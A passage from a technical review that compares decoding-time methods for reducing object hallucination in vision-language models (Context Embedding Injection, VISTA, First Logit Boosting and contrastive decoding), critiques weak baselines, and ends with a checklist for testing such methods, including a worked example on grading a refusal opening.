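The paper prints this formula with "min" where "max" stands above, which must be an error. With "min", the weight could never be positive, and the method would either do nothing or push the hidden state away from the stored one. The paper's example supports "max", since it gives a weight of 0.38 for an M of 0.11, close to the 0.39 that the corrected formula gives with InstructBLIP's settings. The paper also describes β backwards. It warns that a small β keeps the blending active on confident tokens, but in the formula a small β switches it off sooner.

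The static form's weight is the average of the weights the dynamic form used. A developer following the published procedure on a new model therefore has to tune the dynamic form first, even if they only plan to use the static one.

### What the injection experiments found

Fazli and colleagues tested both forms on three models, with a limit of 512 new tokens.

| | COCO: captions with a hallucination | COCO: CHAIR per object | AMBER: CHAIR | AMBER: Hal | AMBER: Cover |
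|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LLaVA-1.5 7B (2023)** | | | | | |
| No intervention | 55.2% | 17.6% | 11.3% | 48.1% | 50.4% |
| Static | 35.2% | 13.8% | 6.4% | 27.3% | 48.6% |
| Dynamic | 34.0% | 10.9% | 5.9% | 25.0% | 48.1% |
| **InstructBLIP 7B (2023)** | | | | | |
| No intervention | 55.6% | 16.6% | 12.8% | 53.5% | 52.7% |
| Static | 32.4% | 8.5% | 6.1% | 31.7% | 53.4% |
| Dynamic | 32.2% | 8.7% | 5.6% | 30.0% | 51.9% |
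| **LLaVA-NeXT 7B (2024)** | | | | | |
| No intervention | 33.0% | 9.4% | 9.3% | 51.3% | 60.6% |
| Static | 26.0% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 47.4% | 57.8% |
| Dynamic | 26.4% | 7.3% | 8.6% | 46.6% | 60.4% |

The reductions are large on the two models from 2023. On LLaVA-NeXT they are much smaller, and the static form raised CHAIR on AMBER while lowering coverage. The same difference appears on MMHal-Bench, where the dynamic form raised LLaVA-1.5's score from 1.59 to 2.42 and lowered its hallucination rate from 72% to 57%, but LLaVA-NeXT stayed at about 3.1 and 47%.

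The dynamic form doubled the number of passes but usually beat the static one by only a point or two. Fazli and colleagues regard the dynamic form mainly as a tool for studying how to adjust an intervention.

Storing the first step may not be essential either. The comparison included CAAC, which adjusts the model's attention to the image and is an earlier method from the same three researchers and a fourth co-author. On LLaVA-1.5, its AMBER results were almost identical to those of the dynamic form. CAAC had a CHAIR of 6.0%, a Hal of 25.0% and a Cover of 48.7%, and the dynamic form had 5.9%, 25.0% and 48.1%. CAAC did worse on InstructBLIP, with a CHAIR of 7.0% against 5.6% for the dynamic form.

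The stored hidden state favors the same opening words as the first-step logits, so Context Embedding Injection may also work partly by encouraging "The". In the example with a weight of 0.38, the method replaced "There" with "The" at the start of a sentence. When the model continued from "There" without the method, it hallucinated.

The other captions that Fazli and colleagues print look similar. All six sentences in a caption of a bathroom start with "The", and most return to the toilet, the sink or the room. These are selected examples, so they can't show how much of the overall gain comes from this effect. An experiment like the one on First Logit Boosting could show this if it boosted "The" by the same amount without using the stored state.

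**Subtracting the text-only hidden state.** VISTA, the method in *The Hidden Life of Tokens*, uses a related vector that should contain less of this preference. It runs the prompt once with the image and once without it. At each layer, it takes the hidden state at the last prompt token from both runs, subtracts the one without the image from the one with it, and adds a multiple of the difference to the hidden states at every later step. A description would probably start with "The" in both runs, so the subtraction should remove much of the preference for that word and leave more of what the image contributed.

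Under greedy decoding, VISTA lowered the share of COCO captions with a hallucination from 46.4% to 20.4% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 38.0% to 27.4% for InstructBLIP. This is better evidence that visual information from the end of the prompt can help later in the response. It isn't conclusive, because VISTA also mixes in logits from the model's late layers, and most of the captions printed in the paper are shorter with VISTA than without it.

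### Access, cost and evidence

Both methods need an open model, but Context Embedding Injection requires deeper access.

| | First Logit Boosting | Static injection | Dynamic injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stores (LLaVA-1.5 7B) | 32,000 logits | A vector of 4,096 numbers | A vector of 4,096 numbers |
| Access | Read and change the logits | Read and change hidden states | The same, plus the output layer |
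| Extra passes | None | One per response | One per token |
| Settings | The same for all three models | Tuned for each model | Tuned for each model |
| Test models | LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, mPLUG-Owl2 | LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, LLaVA-NeXT | LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, LLaVA-NeXT |
| Separate test of "The" | Yes | No | No |

A developer can write First Logit Boosting as an ordinary logits processor that keeps a separate copy of the stored logits for each request. Context Embedding Injection requires changes to the model's code because a logits processor can't change the hidden state at layer 10. A developer who leaves the first token alone can skip the static form's extra pass, because the ordinary first pass already produces the vector to store.

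If a closed service still accepts a logit bias, a developer could try a small constant bias towards "The" as a rough substitute for First Logit Boosting. But this substitute would have no plausibility constraint, so too large a bias could put "The" in the middle of sentences.

No study has compared the two methods directly, but their published baselines for LLaVA-1.5 are close enough for a cautious comparison. On AMBER, First Logit Boosting lowered CHAIR from 11.5% to 6.1%, and static injection lowered it from 11.3% to 6.4%. Static injection did better on Hal (27.3% against 31.6%) but lost about two points of coverage, while First Logit Boosting lost none. On COCO, 35.2% of captions still contained a hallucination with static injection, compared with 43.5% with First Logit Boosting. The gap was wider on InstructBLIP (32.4% against 52.5%). Differences in prompts, sampling settings and length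 limits could explain some of these gaps.

The 11.3% baseline is also much closer to LLaVA-1.5's result with random sampling than to its 7.1% with greedy decoding, so injection's advantage over standard decoding may shrink under greedy decoding, as First Logit Boosting's did.

For a developer generating long captions with an older LLaVA model, First Logit Boosting is the better method to try first because it adds little computation and is easy to remove. Context Embedding Injection is worth the extra work if First Logit Boosting has little effect, as on InstructBLIP. Its weak results on LLaVA-NeXT, the newest model in either study, are a reason to test it on the intended model before building around it.

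## Checking that a gain comes from the intervention

First Logit Boosting and the main contrastive methods all include a plausibility constraint, and researchers often compare them with plain random sampling. If hallucinations fall, the cause could be the constraint rather than the stored logits or the contrast, and it takes a few extra runs to tell which.

### Why plain sampling is a weak baseline

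At T = 1, sampling sometimes picks a token with very low probability. Suppose such tokens have a combined probability of 2% at each step. The risk for a one-word answer is 2%, but the chance of at least one such token in a 100-token caption is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. A single odd word can introduce an object that isn't in the image, and the model then generates the rest of the caption from it.

Greedy decoding never picks these tokens, and the constraint removes most of them. Its setting, β, is usually 0.1, on a scale from 0, where the constraint does nothing, to 1, where it leaves only the top token and is the same as greedy decoding. Yin and colleagues showed the effect on POPE's short answers, but it has many more chances to change the output in captions.

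Ha and colleagues' results for LLaVA-1.5 7B (2023) show that a sampled baseline can be misleading. VCD lowered CHAIR on AMBER when the model sampled, but with greedy decoding it raised CHAIR from 7.1% to 8.2% and the share of captions with a hallucination from 32.4% to 38.0%.

In the CONCOR study, Chen and colleagues tested four contrastive methods on the same model, with and without the constraint. The constraint lowered CHAIR on AMBER for all four. In another of their comparisons, where the unsteered model apparently sampled with its own top-p and top-k limits, CHAIR was 10.5% with VCD and 10.6% without it.

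Greedy decoding isn't always better, though. *Self-Introspective Decoding* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SID, measured the share of COCO captions with a hallucinated object under sampling and greedy decoding. Switching to greedy decoding lowered the share from 51.3% to 49.6% for LLaVA-1.5, hardly changed it for LLaVA-NeXT 8B (2024), and raised it from 51.0% to 54.6% for InstructBLIP (2023). Researchers therefore need to measure the effect on each model.

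### Four controls for contrastive decoding

*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (July 2026) tests whether the contrast in VCD, ICD and SID contributes anything. It replaces the contrast with simpler changes and measures what the contrast does inside the model.

The researchers had three models describe 500 COCO images. VCD, SID and the runs that applied the constraint without the contrast all used sampling at T = 1 with β = 0.1.

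| Captions with a hallucinated object | LLaVA-1.5 7B (2023) | Qwen2.5-VL 7B (2025) | InternVL3-8B (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Constraint only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

On the two newer models, the constraint alone achieved over 90% of the improvement from switching to greedy decoding. VCD and SID include the same constraint but did worse than the constraint alone, so the contrast seems to have cancelled most of the benefit. On LLaVA-1.5, the constraint achieved only about half of the improvement from greedy decoding, and SID did slightly better than the constraint.

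In these results, plain greedy decoding beats sampled contrastive decoding. The study didn't test greedy decoding with a contrast on captions, so the results don't establish whether a contrast would help a model that already decodes greedily.

The study also measured how many words constrained responses shared with greedy ones. At β = 0.1, LLaVA-1.5's constrained responses were more similar to its greedy responses (0.405 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to its unconstrained samples (0.314). The paper presents this as a sign that the constraint pushes sampling towards greedy decoding. But the scores were 0.339 and 0.279 without the constraint, so most of that difference was already present, and the hallucination rates are stronger evidence.

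On 9,000 POPE questions about COCO images, LLaVA-1.5 got 85.5% right with greedy decoding, 85.0% with either VCD or ICD, and 85.9% with SID. Adding the same constant, 0.84, to the gap between "Yes" and "No" on every question gave 86.9%.

The researchers chose that constant using the same questions they scored it on, which favours it a little. A second comparison avoids this problem by applying each method's average effect on the gap equally to all questions. Accuracy rose from 85.0% to 86.5% for VCD and from 85.9% to 86.4% for SID, and fell by 0.1 points for ICD. For VCD and SID, letting the adjustment vary with the image made the answers less accurate.

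The researchers then kept the constraint but replaced the contrast with random numbers that had about the same average and spread. With noise matched to VCD, 51.4% of LLaVA-1.5's captions contained a hallucination, compared with 57.2% with VCD itself. With noise matched to SID, the rate was 51.5%, compared with 51.8% with SID itself.

This control may only repeat the constraint-only run. The paper describes drawing the noise at each step but doesn't make clear whether each token gets its own number. If all tokens share one number, it cancels out in the softmax, leaving only the constraint. Either way, the result counts against VCD, because a change with no information about the image did better.

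In the last test, the researchers checked whether the contrast affects hallucinations and correct answers differently. They applied LLaVA-1.5's output layer to the hidden state after each layer to get the gap between "Yes" and "No" that the model would have if it stopped there. They did this for the original and the degraded input and subtracted one gap from the other. At α = 1, the difference at the final layer is how far the contrast pushes the answer towards "Yes".

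They compared 3,453 correct "Yes" answers with about 260 hallucinated ones. The AUC below is the chance that the contrast pushes a randomly chosen hallucinated answer less towards "Yes" than a randomly chosen correct one.

| At the final layer | VCD | ICD | SID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average push on hallucinated answers | +3.32 | −0.17 | +1.61 |
| Average push on correct answers | +3.60 | −0.06 | +3.11 |
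| Hallucinated answers pushed towards "Yes" | 96.5% | 25.7% | 79.7% |
| AUC | 52.3% | 63.9% | 69.1% |

VCD's push was large relative to the median gap of 3.16 before any contrast, but it was almost the same for both groups. The information VCD needed was available early in the model. By layer 8, a linear probe on the hidden states could detect whether the object was in the image (AUC 95.8%), and by layer 12 another could identify hallucinated answers (AUC 97.0%). VCD's push stayed small through those layers and peaked at layer 19, and later layers undid most of it.

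The study attributes this to information about the object that remains in the degraded passes. Probes could still detect the object from those passes, with AUCs of 78% for VCD, 80% for SID and 94% for ICD, and subtracting one pass from the other cancels much of the information both contain.

A test may find nothing because it is too insensitive. To rule this out, the researchers built an artificial push that was selective by design, and it scored an AUC of almost 89% on the same test. They also found that the test would have detected a selective effect 9 to 24 times smaller than the methods' actual pushes.

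The evidence against VCD is strong, but the paper overstates its case by calling the contrast unrelated to hallucination for all three methods. SID's AUC of 69.1% is well above chance, and SID pushed correct answers about 1.5 further towards "Yes" than hallucinated ones. The paper discounts this because both pushes point the same way and because hallucination explains under 3% of the variation in the push. But a constant bias towards "No" could offset the part of the push that both groups share, and the percentage is low partly because only 7% of the "Yes" answers were hallucinations.

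In captions, SID raised real objects more than hallucinated ones among the ten most likely tokens at each step. It did so on all three models, while VCD showed no consistent difference. SID's result agrees with the multiple-choice results in CONCOR, where its contrast usually favoured the real object. Even so, SID did worse than the constraint alone on both newer models, so a contrast that favours the right objects on average does not always improve the finished captions.

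### Removing the constraint

Huo and colleagues had run the opposite test in 2024, keeping the contrast and removing the constraint.

| LLaVA-1.5 7B (2023), sampling | POPE accuracy, random | POPE accuracy, adversarial | Captions with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 84.9% | 78.7% | 51.3% |
| VCD | 87.7% | 80.9% | 48.0% |
| VCD without the constraint | 83.3% | 76.2% | 51.9% |
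| ICD | 86.9% | 79.1% | 48.7% |
| ICD without the constraint | 82.7% | 75.4% | 52.2% |
| SID | 88.8% | 82.6% | 45.0% |
| SID without the constraint | 87.2% | 82.2% | 46.5% |

Without the constraint, VCD and ICD did worse than plain sampling on all three measures. This shows that they need the constraint, but not that the constraint produces their entire gain. Subtracting logits can promote nonsense tokens, which the constraint is meant to block, so removing it may hide a real benefit from the subtraction. The constraint-only run in the July study is a more direct test of how much of the gain comes from the constraint.

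SID kept 4.8 points of its 6.3-point improvement on captions. Applying it to greedy decoding lowered the share of captions with a hallucination from 49.6% to 44.2%. SID also did better than greedy decoding, which contradicts the July study, where greedy decoding (50.0%) beat sampled SID (51.8%).

SID improved on sampling by similar amounts in the two studies, with reductions of 6.3 and 5.6 points. The greedy decoding baseline improved on sampling by only 1.7 points in Huo and colleagues' tests but by 7.4 in the July study. Both studies used 500 COCO images and similar prompts, but they drew their images separately and set different length limits.

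SID's lead on POPE also depends on the baseline. On the adversarial split, Huo and colleagues report 79.3% for greedy decoding and 83.3% with SID. Yin and colleagues measured 83.6% for the same model with greedy decoding alone. It is still unclear whether SID improves on a well-run greedy baseline.

### First Logit Boosting as a worked case

The main gain reported for First Logit Boosting is the difference between captions sampled with and without it. Ha and colleagues' supplementary results allow a more careful comparison.

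| LLaVA-1.5 7B (2023), AMBER | CHAIR | Hal | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 11.5% | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Sampling, boosting without the constraint | 7.8% | 39.7% | 50.2% |
| Sampling, full method | 6.1% | 31.6% | 50.4% |
| Greedy decoding | 7.1% | 32.4% | 50.5% |
| Greedy decoding, full method | 4.9% | 25.2% | 48.8% |

Switching to greedy decoding alone lowers CHAIR by 4.4 points, about 80% of the reported gain. With sampling, First Logit Boosting beats greedy decoding by only one point on CHAIR and 0.8 points on Hal, which is less than the spread between its own runs.

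The fairest comparison is between the two greedy rows, because greedy decoding never picks the unlikely tokens that the constraint removes. First Logit Boosting lowers CHAIR by 2.2 points and Hal by 7.2. With about 1,000 images, chance would rarely produce a difference of 7.2 points. But Cover falls by 1.7 points, so the captions mention less of what is in the image. A developer who already uses greedy decoding should expect this smaller gain and the drop in Cover.

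The constraint can't explain the whole gain in the sampled runs either, because First Logit Boosting still lowered CHAIR from 11.5% to 7.8% without it. However, the boost may itself make sampling less random. Tokens that make no sense in an English caption probably have low logits at every step, including the first, so adding the stored logits pushes them down further. If the stored and current logits were identical, a weight of 0.3 would have the same effect as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.77. A run at that temperature without the boost would show how much of the drop in CHAIR comes from less random sampling.

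The paper doesn't report the constraint-only run on AMBER that this check requires. It does report one on POPE, where accuracy on the random split rose from 82.9% to 84.6% both with the constraint alone and with the full method. The two also matched on the other splits and on MME. The entire gain therefore came from the constraint, but a comparison with sampling alone would have attributed it to First Logit Boosting.

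For captions, the July study partly fills the gap. Its sampled baseline for LLaVA-1.5 on COCO, 57.4%, is almost identical to Ha and colleagues' 57.5%. The constraint alone lowered this rate to 53.4%, greedy decoding to 50.0% and First Logit Boosting to 43.5%. The images and some settings differed, but the larger drop suggests that First Logit Boosting does more than make sampling greedier.

The results support the claim that First Logit Boosting reduces object hallucination in LLaVA-1.5's captions more than greedy decoding does. They don't show that stored visual information is the reason, since boosting "The" alone produced most of the gain under sampling.

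### A checklist for testing a method

The first few checks are the cheapest, and a method that fails them may not need the rest.

1. Run the unsteered model with greedy decoding, then add the method to greedy decoding too. It counts against the method if sampling with it is no better than plain greedy decoding, or if its gain disappears under greedy decoding, as VCD's did on AMBER.

2. If the method includes a plausibility constraint, run the constraint alone with the same β and temperature. Matching results mean that the rest of the method adds nothing, as with First Logit Boosting on POPE. Any top-p or top-k limit should also be the same in every run.

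3. Try changing a single token's logit. For yes/no questions, add a constant to "Yes" and choose its size on separate questions. For captions, raise only "The". If this does as well as the full method, the method's extra information about the image isn't improving the score.

4. Replace the method's signal with one of the same size that contains no information about the image. Noise must differ from token to token, or it will have no effect. For First Logit Boosting, a better control would be the stored logits from a different photograph. If captions of the kitchen improve just as much with logits from a picture of a beach, the improvement doesn't come from what the model saw in the kitchen.

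5. Report object coverage and response length. It counts against the method if either falls along with the hallucination rate. Changes in style can matter too. Chen and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 continue captions of 120 images after either a neutral passage or a more descriptive one that named no new objects. With the descriptive passage, the share of continuations with a hallucination rose from 20.0% to 31.7%, although the length was the same and the error rate per object hardly changed.

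6. Test harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, and ordinary questions as well. More refusals or lower accuracy on these count against the method. Under greedy decoding, Huo and colleagues found that VCD lowered LLaVA-1.5's score on MME from 1,511 to 1,489, while SID raised it to 1,520.

7. Use data from another source and keep the settings fixed. A gain that disappears was probably specific to the first dataset. A probe also fails this check if a text-only classifier does about as well, as CLIP's did on harmful requests.

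8. Grade the full response. If the first token improves but the finished text doesn't, the method has changed only how the response begins.

9. Repeat the test on a newer model. A much smaller gain suggests that the method fixed a weakness of older models. In the July study, SID improved on plain sampling by 5.6 points on LLaVA-1.5, 1.6 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.3 on InternVL3. Ha and colleagues tested First Logit Boosting only on models from 2023, so it hasn't passed this check.

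### Applying the checklist to a safety opening

Suppose a developer starts every flagged response with "Sorry, I can't help with that, because" and tests this opening on 200 harmful requests. The model gives 90 unsafe responses without the opening. When the opening is added, a scorer that looks for refusal phrases finds one in all 200 responses and reports an attack success rate of zero. But human graders who read the full responses find harmful instructions in 70 of them, so the opening lowered the unsafe rate only from 45% to 35%.

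When the opening is fixed, the developer should grade full responses first. Graders should judge the text after the opening without knowing which system wrote it. To hide the source, the developer can remove the opening from the steered responses and any initial refusal from the unsteered ones before grading.

The baseline should use the same decoding rule as the steered model. If the software also chooses among several candidate sentences, the developer needs a run with selection but no opening, to measure the effect of selection alone. To test the wording, the developer can compare the opening with the single word "Sorry" and with a neutral phrase of similar length, such as "Looking at this picture, I can see that". If the neutral phrase prevents as many unsafe responses as the opening, the opening's refusal doesn't explain the gain.

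Harmless requests need two separate tests. Putting the opening on all of them shows how much damage a false alarm does. Running them through the whole system, including the detector, shows how often false alarms occur.

The developer should then repeat the test with attacks from another source and on a newer model. If the newer model gives only 14 unsafe responses to the same 200 requests, the opening can prevent at most 14, and a few extra refusals of harmless requests could outweigh that benefit.
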